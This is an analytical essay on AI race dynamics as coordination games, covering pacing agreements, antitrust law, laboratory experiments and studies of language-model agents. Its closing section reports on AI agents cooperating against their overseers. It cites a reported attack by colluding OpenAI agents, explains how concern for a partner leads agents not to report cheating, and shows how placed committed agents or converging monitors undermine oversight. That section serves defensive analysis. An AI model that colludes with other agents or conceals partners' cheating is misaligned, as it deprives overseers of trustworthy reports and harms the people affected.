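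If the authority ever set a limit on pace, its membership would matter more. Suppose its three founders kept to the limit while Musk's company, the fourth leading US developer, raced. With harm averaged over rivals, each founder would get 6.7, which is more than the 5 from a general race but slightly less than the 7 it could get by defecting alone. A contract that dissolved when any founder left would give each a reason to stay, because leaving would start a general race and reduce its payoff from 6.7 to 5. Musk's company would get 8 by staying out and 10 by joining.

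### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to slow the release of better products is an obvious target. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements.

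A safety motive is not a complete defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

Even a one-sided conditional promise can cause legal trouble. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors that the company would stop cutting prices if its only rival did the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An AI developer's promise to slow down if its competitors do has a similar structure, though it concerns danger rather than price.

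The companies can lawfully coordinate in several ways. They can jointly ask Congress to require pacing, since antitrust law protects petitions to the government. A company that slows down because a statute requires it to has not made an agreement with its rivals. The companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposal in advance. Courts usually weigh the benefits of safety standards against their harm to competition rather than condemning them outright. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. ABC News reported Altman's view that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before addressing safety. That is right for audits and evaluators but much less certain for a joint limit on speed.

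The economic version of the objection is that coordination protects incumbents. 李 reports that some in the industry worry the new standards body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who may have little part in writing its rules. Meta and many of those developers would not be covered at first, but could be later if their models became capable enough. A start-up might be unable to afford an expensive audit that Google could easily pay for.

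Developers might also want joint pacing partly because it would raise prices and lower research spending, not only because it would improve safety. Companies that would pace only if they could keep the extra profits are proposing a cartel. Suppose those profits account for 3 of the 10 each developer gets from joint pacing in the running example. If a regulator removed them, joint pacing would be worth 7, less than the 8 from racing alone, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

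Defenders of coordination can reply that a limit at the frontier mainly restrains the leaders and gives smaller developers time to catch up. That holds if small companies are exempt and the limit applies to capability or speed, but a costly licence for every developer would hold back the smaller ones more than the leaders. The opposition from Meta and Nvidia is weak evidence either way. Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers and would lose from a real slowdown, while Meta could fear either a slowdown or rules written by its rivals.

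An agreement would be easier to defend if any developer could join on the same terms and if it left prices and existing products alone. Its limits could also expire unless an independent body found that the danger still justified them. Those features would burden sincere companies very little, but they would remove most of what a cartel wants.

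## When one holdout can undo restraint

A pacing agreement can also fail because a single developer stays out. The earlier examples with three or more developers averaged the harm from a racer over the group, so the others could tolerate some racing. If one developer's system can cause a disaster for everyone, the others may not be able to tolerate any racing.

In a *weakest-link game*, the group's result depends on its least cooperative member. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a round, low-lying island divided like a pie, where each owner builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so any extra height on the others is wasted.

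One holdout can undo restraint in an AI race if the main danger is loss of control over the most advanced system, since the fastest developer determines when that system exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the leading firm is above the safety threshold, so a leader that races cancels the effect of other firms' caution. A racing firm well behind the frontier doesn't have this effect until it reaches the threshold.

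Other dangers fit the dike comparison less well. Ten careless developers probably give criminals more opportunities than one does. Careful developers may also be able to partly protect people against careless ones. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones.

### Why confidence has to grow with numbers

If each of *n* rivals independently paces with probability *p*, all of them pace with probability *p* to the power *n*. Suppose a developer that paces gets 10 if every rival paces and 0 if any rival races, while a developer that races gets 8 if every rival paces and 5 otherwise. It should pace only if there is at least a 5/7 chance that all its rivals will. It therefore needs this much confidence in each:

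| Number of rivals | Chance that all pace if each is 90% likely to | Confidence needed in each rival | Confidence needed with a promise of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 71% | 33% |
| 2 | 81% | 85% | 58% |
| 4 | 66% | 92% | 76% |
| 9 | 39% | 96% | 89% |
| 19 | 14% | 98% | 94% |

The last column assumes that a sponsor guarantees a payoff of 4 to any developer that paces while a rival races. The guarantee helps less in larger groups and could cost more. If only one of five developers raced, the sponsor would have to pay the other four.

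Real developers' decisions are correlated. When each of the four rivals is 90% likely to pace, the chance that all four pace is 66% if they decide independently, but close to 90% if they would all respond the same way to a law or accident. In a large group, anything that moves developers together is therefore more useful than the same reassurance given to each separately.

### Large groups and pairs in the laboratory

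Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the classic experiment on weakest-link games, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). They had 107 students, in seven groups of 14 to 16, play ten rounds without talking. In each round, every student chose a number from 1 to 7, which can be thought of as a level of effort. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

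Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any number was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, because going higher alone wasted money and going lower alone pulled down the minimum.

In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7 and 2% chose 1, but no group's lowest choice was above 4. The students saw this minimum and lowered their choices. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and the minimum in every group was 1. When students played in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

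A student deciding between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if there is at least a 50% chance that everybody else will. That requires being at least 50% sure of the other person in a pair, but about 95% sure of each of the other 14 people in a group of 15. A member of a fixed pair can also stay at 7 for a round or two, hoping the partner follows, whereas in a large group one person's patience can't raise the minimum.

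*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) examines how players' learning could produce such results. Players begin with different guesses about one another, and the lowest of 15 guesses is usually lower than the lowest of two. If players then move towards the minimum they have seen, a large group can slide to the bottom even though hardly anyone wanted to start there.

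After the ten rounds, Van Huyck and colleagues temporarily stopped charging most of the large groups for effort, so choosing 7 never earned less than choosing a lower number. Most students moved up to 7. When the charge returned, the groups fell back to the lowest number. A subsidy that removes the whole cost of restraint may therefore have no lasting effect.

### A small raise that outlasted itself

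In an experiment reported in *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006), a less generous incentive had a more lasting effect. Subjects played employees in firms of four, and each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. An employee earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they worked, plus a bonus for each hour worked by the employee who worked least. The bonus was initially 6 points per hour, so employees earned 240 each if all four worked 40 hours and 200 each if nobody worked. An employee who worked 40 hours while a colleague worked none earned 0.

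Most firms settled into low effort. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14, and coordination improved. The larger raises had no more effect than the smallest, and when the researchers later reduced the bonus, effort barely fell.

The payoffs don't explain why a small raise did so well. For 40 hours to be a better choice than none, an employee must be 94% confident that each of the three colleagues will also work 40 hours when the bonus rate is 6, 85% confident when it is 8, and 71% confident when it is 14. If employees had decided by that calculation, the largest raise should have worked much better than the small one.

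Brandts and Cooper's explanation, quoted in the blog post *Coordination (Games) in Organizations* (2006), is that the raise gave employees a signal to move at the same time. Nearly all of them increased their effort after a raise of any size. If enough made a large increase, the others generally followed.

A pacing agreement might get the same benefit from a modest reward that starts for every member on a known date, such as a tax credit or faster approval for data centres. In the version with four rivals, raising the payoff from joint restraint from 10 to 11 would lower the confidence needed in each rival only from 92% to 89%, so the shared date might matter more than the size of the reward. But the firms in the experiment had only four members, all with the same interests, and every employee could see that low effort was hurting them. A developer that thinks it is winning the race has no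 comparable reason to look for a way out of it.

### Starting with two and adding the rest

Large groups can coordinate well if they start small and grow gradually. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) reports an experiment in which groups that began with 12 members fell to low effort, as in earlier studies. Other groups began with two members, who found it easier to coordinate, and gradually grew to 12. Some of these groups also slipped as they grew, but others reached 12 members with effort well above the minimum. Growth did not help when newcomers hadn't seen what the group had done before they joined.

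A related experiment, *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014), tested the effect of growth rate in a public-good game, in which each player is tempted to let the others contribute. Small cooperative groups took in people from groups that had cooperated less. Groups that grew slowly cooperated more than groups that grew quickly, and both their original members and their newcomers earned more.

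For AI developers, this suggests starting with the two or three leaders. Two leaders would each need 71% confidence in the other, three would each need 85% confidence in each of the others, and ten developers starting together would each need 96%. After a few months, newcomers could read evaluators' reports on whether the first group had kept to the limit.

Rivals' records of restraint could lead a developer to pace instead of race. A developer with nine rivals, each 95% likely to pace, sees a 63% chance that all nine will, and races. If seven of them had a record that raised its confidence in each to 99%, that chance would rise to 84%, and the developer would pace.

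The founders would have to be far enough ahead that developers still outside could not yet create the danger on their own. In the laboratory, people waiting to join did not affect the group's payoff, but a developer outside a pacing agreement can use the wait to catch up, so the founders can't add members as slowly as they like. An entry rule that brings in several developers at once, like the minimum-participation clauses discussed earlier, is faster but gives up some of the advantage of a record.

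### Making exclusion hurt

In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel (2016) let players choose whom to play with and how much effort to make. Two players were linked only if both agreed, and players with more links could earn more. Groups in which everyone had to play with everyone tended towards low effort. When players could choose their partners, nearly all reached the highest effort, even in groups of 24. Players who made high efforts refused to play with those who didn't, and the excluded players raised their effort to get back in.

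*Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment in which players could leave their group and groups could merge. Larger groups could earn more, and most communities ended up with large groups at the efficient outcome. These grew from small "seed groups" whose members expected high effort and trusted each other not to panic over an occasional lapse. AI developers would need some of the same tolerance, because an ambiguous benchmark score or a late report could otherwise end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

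Players in Riedl and colleagues' study could exclude others throughout, so we can't tell whether effort would have stayed high without that option. A pacing agreement that relied on exclusion would have to keep membership valuable for as long as the agreement lasted. Members might, for example, share safety research and details of attempted attacks.

However, exclusion would protect developers less in an AI race than it protected players in these experiments. A player who cut off a low-effort partner no longer suffered from that partner's low effort, but a developer that refuses to work with a racer remains exposed to whatever the racer builds. Exclusion can still punish the racer, but it protects members only against some narrower dangers, such as an unsafe system connecting to their networks. To deter racing, membership would therefore have to be worth more than a developer could gain by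 racing, which could be a great deal for one that expected to win.

### The lead as a limit on slowing down

China is the holdout that American developers mention most often. Amodei argues that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he gives two reasons to fear being overtaken. The Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

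On this view, the total time that leading developers can gain for safety work by slowing down before their rivals catch up equals their lead, however much they slow. If US developers are six months ahead and slow to half the speed of their Chinese rivals, the rivals catch up after 12 months. The US developers make six months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain six months for safety work. If they slow only to three quarters of the Chinese speed, their lead lasts 24 months, and they again gain six.

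Amodei wants more time, and he thinks even an extra year or two would be well worth having. His September essay asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against smugglers and stop Chinese developers from using data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

The AI Futures Project considers this far too little. Lifland writes that making the risk "very small", as Amodei hopes to do, would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead. If safety needed five years and the lead was six months, slowing down alone would provide a tenth of the time. Lifland concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. He favours an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American developers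 would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

Amodei and Lifland both want to coordinate with China, the third step of Amodei's plan, but they disagree about how much safety work can achieve before that happens. If Amodei is right, failing to coordinate with China would leave the plan weaker but still useful. If Lifland is right, a slowdown by democracies alone mainly postpones the danger, and its chief value is to give diplomats more time.

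Parrack thinks it is easy to misjudge both how much of its lead the US can give up and what it would lose by doing so. A lead of a few months is worth little if China can steal a model's weights overnight, and US companies could use a slower period to improve their security. Computing power is the more durable American advantage. One leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would allow research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. American developers could therefore give up part of their lead, then match the pace of Chinese research with a fraction of their computing power.

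That estimate is rough, and Parrack acknowledges that it would be less reassuring if China pooled its chips or export controls failed. It also addresses only the fear of falling behind. The United States could keep up with a racing China by matching its speed, but both countries would still be in danger if that speed were too fast for safety work.

### Would China prefer joint restraint?

Chinese officials and commentators have reason to doubt that they are being offered a stag hunt. Two days after Amodei's essay, the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" whose true purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper has political motives, but Amodei did ask for slower development and tighter chip controls in the same essay.

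Suppose chip controls would keep China behind for as long as both sides slowed down, reducing the value of joint restraint to China from 10 to 7. Racing while the United States held back would still be worth 8, so China would race whatever it expected the United States to do. The controls that give American developers more time to slow down alone may therefore remove China's reason to slow down with them. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and cites a warning that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent.

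Washington could offer to relax its chip controls once China accepted verification, which would make membership valuable, as in the experiments. But chips may be a weaker incentive than they seem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions the same week.

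Public statements aren't conclusive evidence of what either government wants. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to address the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, while President Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to coordinate. The two presidents did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither country gives up much under that agreement, and it doesn't limit the speed of development.

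### Developers that publish their models

Open-weight developers make the weakest link harder to protect because they publish their models for anyone to run. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can often remove the safeguards with further training. Safety then depends on the least careful user as well as the least careful developer. The best open models, which come from China, trail the leading closed ones, so frontier developers have some warning of which capabilities will become public next.

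A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows why some developers might refuse to slow down. In passages that Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu expects AI to match his specialist programming within a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would build the same models anyway, and writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

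So far, Liu reasons like a player in a stag hunt, who might stop if the others did. But he also wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He might consider an agreement that slowed everyone down but left the best models in those companies' hands worse than the race. Liu doesn't speak for DeepSeek, let alone China. Still, an agreement would be easier for people who share his views to accept if it allowed open releases below an agreed level of danger and required closed developers to share some of the benefits of what they held back.

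### A hotline without an operator

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI accidents but not to slow AI development. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced that the countries had agreed to set up a communication channel and a dialogue on AI, with the next round of talks due by November (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

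In mid-November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the new dialogue would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, just before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

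Earlier hotlines between the United States and China often failed when they were needed. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. China also left a military telephone link unused during the 2022 crisis over Taiwan and the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon. That link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow for responding to a swarm of AI agents spreading across the internet.

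Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful about regular meetings. They find that the United States and China can keep such talks going when the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. They recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on their militaries' talks on safety at sea.

A working channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack. It could also make sure that an accident in one country alarmed both, which matters if fear is to make them act at the same time. But each government would hear only about what had already gone wrong, and only if the country responsible chose to call. Neither could see how fast the other was developing AI, so the channel can't give them the confidence they need to pace development jointly.

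## Small changes in populations of AI agents

AI agents can play the same kinds of games as the companies that build them, for example when agents from different developers trade or share a task. The payoffs may match those in the two-developer example, but agents are easier to change than developers. An engineer can copy an agent, rewrite its instructions or retrain it, so its mistakes and its expectations of others are partly design choices.

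In the earlier group of ten developers, mistakes favoured pacing in the long run only if developers strayed from it far less often than from racing. No company could promise that, but an engineer could get close with software agents by letting them experiment when results are poor and stopping them once results are good. Copying an agent can also remove the need to guess what the other will do, because someone who writes one rule for both copies can compare 10 with 5 and have both pace. This works only if the copies behave alike and nobody else controls either of them.

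### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. *Independent learners* do this while treating each other as part of the environment. Suppose two of them play the two-developer game, and each starts by pacing half the time. Racing then earns more on average, so both race more and more until they race all the time. Independent learners often settle on the risk-dominant action because a learner with no experience acts more or less at random, so its partner faces the even odds that define risk dominance.

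In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) changed a single agent's reward to include its partners' rewards. Groups with such an agent were more likely to reach the cooperative outcome, including in video-game-like environments where the agents learned from raw pixels. The change could also raise that agent's own long-run payoff.

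If A adds *w* times B's payoff to its own in the two-developer game, A's belief threshold becomes (5 − 3*w*)/(7 + 7*w*). The threshold is 71% when *w* is 0, 33% when *w* is 0.5 and 14% when *w* is 1. B is selfish and still needs A to pace 71% of the time, so the outcome depends on whether A learns to pace before B gives up.

Suppose each agent's odds of pacing rise or fall in proportion to how much more or less reward it gets from pacing than from racing. If both start at 50% and *w* is 1, B slips to pacing about 47% of the time, but by then A is pacing 71% of the time. B then recovers, and both end up pacing. If *w* is 0.5, B stops pacing slightly too soon and both end up racing. The outcome switches at a *w* of about 0.52, so a modest concern for the partner may achieve nothing even though it lowers A's threshold a lot.

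Caring about B doesn't leave A open to exploitation in this game. If B always races, an A with a *w* of 1 gets 8 from pacing and 10 from racing, so it races too. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where racing against a pacer yields 12, the same A would keep pacing against a racer and get none of the 12 itself, because that total is still higher than the 10 from both racing.

### Language models that agree on a name

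Language models can also reach an equilibrium without retraining, by reacting to a record of recent play. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the naming game that Centola and colleagues used with people. Most of their populations had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list. They gained 100 points each if they matched and lost 50 each if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention the larger group.

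The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With ten letters to choose from, populations of every model agreed on one, and populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

When the only choices were the letters Q and M, agents with no history showed no significant preference. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3 and all 40 of Llama 3.1 settled on M, compared with 26 of 40 for Claude. Agents reacted differently to the same experience when the letters were swapped. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time.

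The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and introduced committed agents that always chose the other. These are the numbers needed to convert the whole population:

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

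Claude's 21% is close to the 25% that Centola and colleagues found with people. The rewards can't explain why the other figures vary so much, because both letters earned the same reward and every agent's belief threshold was 50%. The figures for Llama 3 are only roughly comparable with the rest, since its agents remembered three interactions instead of five.

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. Their behaviour resembles Bergin and Lipman's example, where mistakes are more likely near one equilibrium than near the other. An engineer who wants a population of agents to keep a safe convention therefore needs to know how often the agents stray from that convention, and can't work this out from the payoffs.

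Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a coordination game from their training data and reproduced the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, responds that every model they asked identified the game as one against a single opponent. If agents had kept using the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters, and no minority could have changed an established convention. This is a good answer for the naming game, where no letter is correct. Recognition is a more serious worry in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because the training data probably includes many discussions of how people ought to play them.

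### Larger groups and better-connected agents

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how four models respond to each possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate larger populations. In one GPT-4o example, the favoured word won 63% of the time in the smallest population shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Luck in the first few interactions can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance events average out in a large one, so it ends up in whichever basin of attraction it started in. A small push at the start is therefore less likely to matter among thousands of agents.

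Testing a single agent can also lead to wrong predictions about a population. A lone Llama agent preferred one of two words, but populations of six or more favoured the other.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents with the same probabilities on networks. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they were in the best-connected positions, 16% in random positions and 35% in the least-connected positions. Populations on networks were usually easier to tip than populations where any agent could meet any other, though the reverse was sometimes true for Llama.

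But a committed minority doesn't always persuade the rest of a group. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), where agents influenced each other's opinions, committed agents disrupted consensus without persuading the others. The share of Llama populations that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0%. Rewards for matching may explain some of the difference from the naming game, where an agent loses points when it fails to match its partner.

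Outside the laboratory, populations of AI agents will often mix models from several developers. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games with mixed populations from seven model families, in which the stronger model's convention took over. The developer with the most capable agents might therefore set conventions for other developers' agents without persuading any rival to adopt them.

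### Models in an AI race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Seven models played the two-player version: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Several of these are small, inexpensive models rather than their developers' best.

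People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that rate, at 54%. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Sonnet 5 at 22% and Opus 5 at 33%.

The models also played more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns, and people produced all of them. GPT-5-nano produced one of three mostly safe patterns 95% of the time, and Opus 5 always produced one of two patterns. Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. People's choices varied widely at every level of risk. Copies of one model could therefore all change their behaviour at the same threshold, so a small change in perceived danger might make a whole population start or stop racing.

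The instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt, describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so these figures can't isolate the effect of group size.

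Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The stronger models might do much better, but they were not given this test.

### Dilemmas with a story attached

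*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a wider range of games. GPT-5.1 turned risks from a public database maintained at MIT into 1,535 short dilemmas, most of them with high stakes. In one, two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Each model read the story separately from each side and chose an action for each. The researchers counted a success when the two choices together gave the highest total payoff.

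The scenarios included *Chicken*, in which each side wants to be aggressive while the other gives way, but mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both. In *Battle of the Sexes*, both sides want to match but prefer different options. These were the average results:

| Game | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
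| Coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict of interest | 28 | 100% |

Models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases overall. In stag hunts, the rate ranged from 85% for Gemini 3 Flash to 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, both sides of a stag hunt chose the safe option about 19% of the time. Another 24% of stag hunts ended in neither of these outcomes, and in most of those the two sides chose differently, even though the same model played both. Copies of a model can act differently when they read different accounts of the same situation and their answers involve some randomness.

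A cooperative model also did worse with other models than with itself. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome in 88% of games against itself but in 67% when Cobben and colleagues paired its answers with those of other models. Most of the drop came from prisoner's dilemmas, where its partners defected.

Small changes in presentation also affected outcomes. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by about 11 percentage points. With only the numbers and no story, models in the prisoner's dilemma chose mutual defection 91% of the time. Shuffling the options in coordination games lowered success by about 10 points, which suggests many models had been using the first option as a focal point.

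Cobben and colleagues then added text to the prompts for six models to test five mechanisms: a message from the other side, a contract binding the other side, penalties, side payments and advice from a mediator. All five raised the average rate of best outcomes. The mediator raised it most, by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%, and the contract least, by 3.

The mediator's success is less impressive than it looks, because the model read in the added text that a respected expert recommended the cooperative action, which is close to being given the answer. The result does show that a trusted recommendation can coordinate agents with little effort, but a dishonest mediator could presumably use the same trust to coordinate them on something harmful.

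The contract did badly partly because it backfired in Chicken. Models that learned the other side would give way often chose aggression. Since both sides received the same assurance, the rate of mutual aggression rose from 6% to 38%. Messages raised it to 26%. Because assurances that help in a stag hunt can do harm in Chicken, engineers who add them to agents' instructions need to know which game the agents are in.

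### What prompted models can't show about companies

These experiments don't show how Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would behave in a race. A model playing a company has no investors, staff or competing departments, and it loses nothing if the imaginary company fails. If one sentence about an executive can raise unsafe play by 98 points, the result depends mainly on what the researcher wrote. A model's behaviour also isn't evidence of how its maker would behave. Anthropic could race even though Claude was cautious in the race game, and Google could hold back even though Gemini took risks.

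Even if AI agents match human averages, they may not respond to their opponents as people do. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe play was within two points of people's, but people responded strongly to their opponent's last move and the model hardly did. A policy that worked in a simulated race between copies of that model could therefore fail with people. Such simulations are better suited to finding mistakes in an experiment's design before researchers pay human subjects.

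The results are more directly relevant when executives or officials ask a model for advice, because the models in *GT-HARMBENCH* had a similar role. In the autonomous weapons scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits. If both sides in a real dispute consulted similar models, the models' tendencies could influence which equilibrium the two sides reached. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 are about a year old, though, and newer models may give different advice.

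### When agents cooperate against their overseers

Cooperation between AI agents is not always good for people. Passaro and colleagues note that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of joint projects in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. From their side, the agents coordinated successfully. The people who ran the test were not players in the agents' game, so its payoffs did not include their losses.

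Any measure that adds up only the agents' rewards has the same problem. When two pricing agents learn to keep prices high, they reach their payoff-dominant equilibrium, but their customers pay more.

Giving an agent a stake in its partner's reward can also weaken oversight. Suppose an agent earns 5 for reporting a partner that cheats, and the partner loses 10 if reported. A selfish agent reports the partner, but an agent that values the partner's reward more than half as much as its own stays silent. Developers might therefore want agents to value each other's rewards when they share a task, but not when one checks the other's work.

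Committed minorities can likewise protect a population of agents or corrupt it. If the 3% figure for well-connected positions applied to a group of 1,200 agents, 36 agents in those positions could overturn a convention of cheating or establish one. An attacker could place a few committed agents where many others would interact with them, without having to hack the others. Operators can make this harder by controlling which agents occupy the best-connected positions and by watching for agents that never change their behaviour.

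Using more agents as monitors only partly solves the problem, because they can converge on a mistake. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, populations built from four of the eight models reliably reached confident agreement on false claims through discussion. An operator with several monitors would do better to collect their reports before letting them talk to each other.
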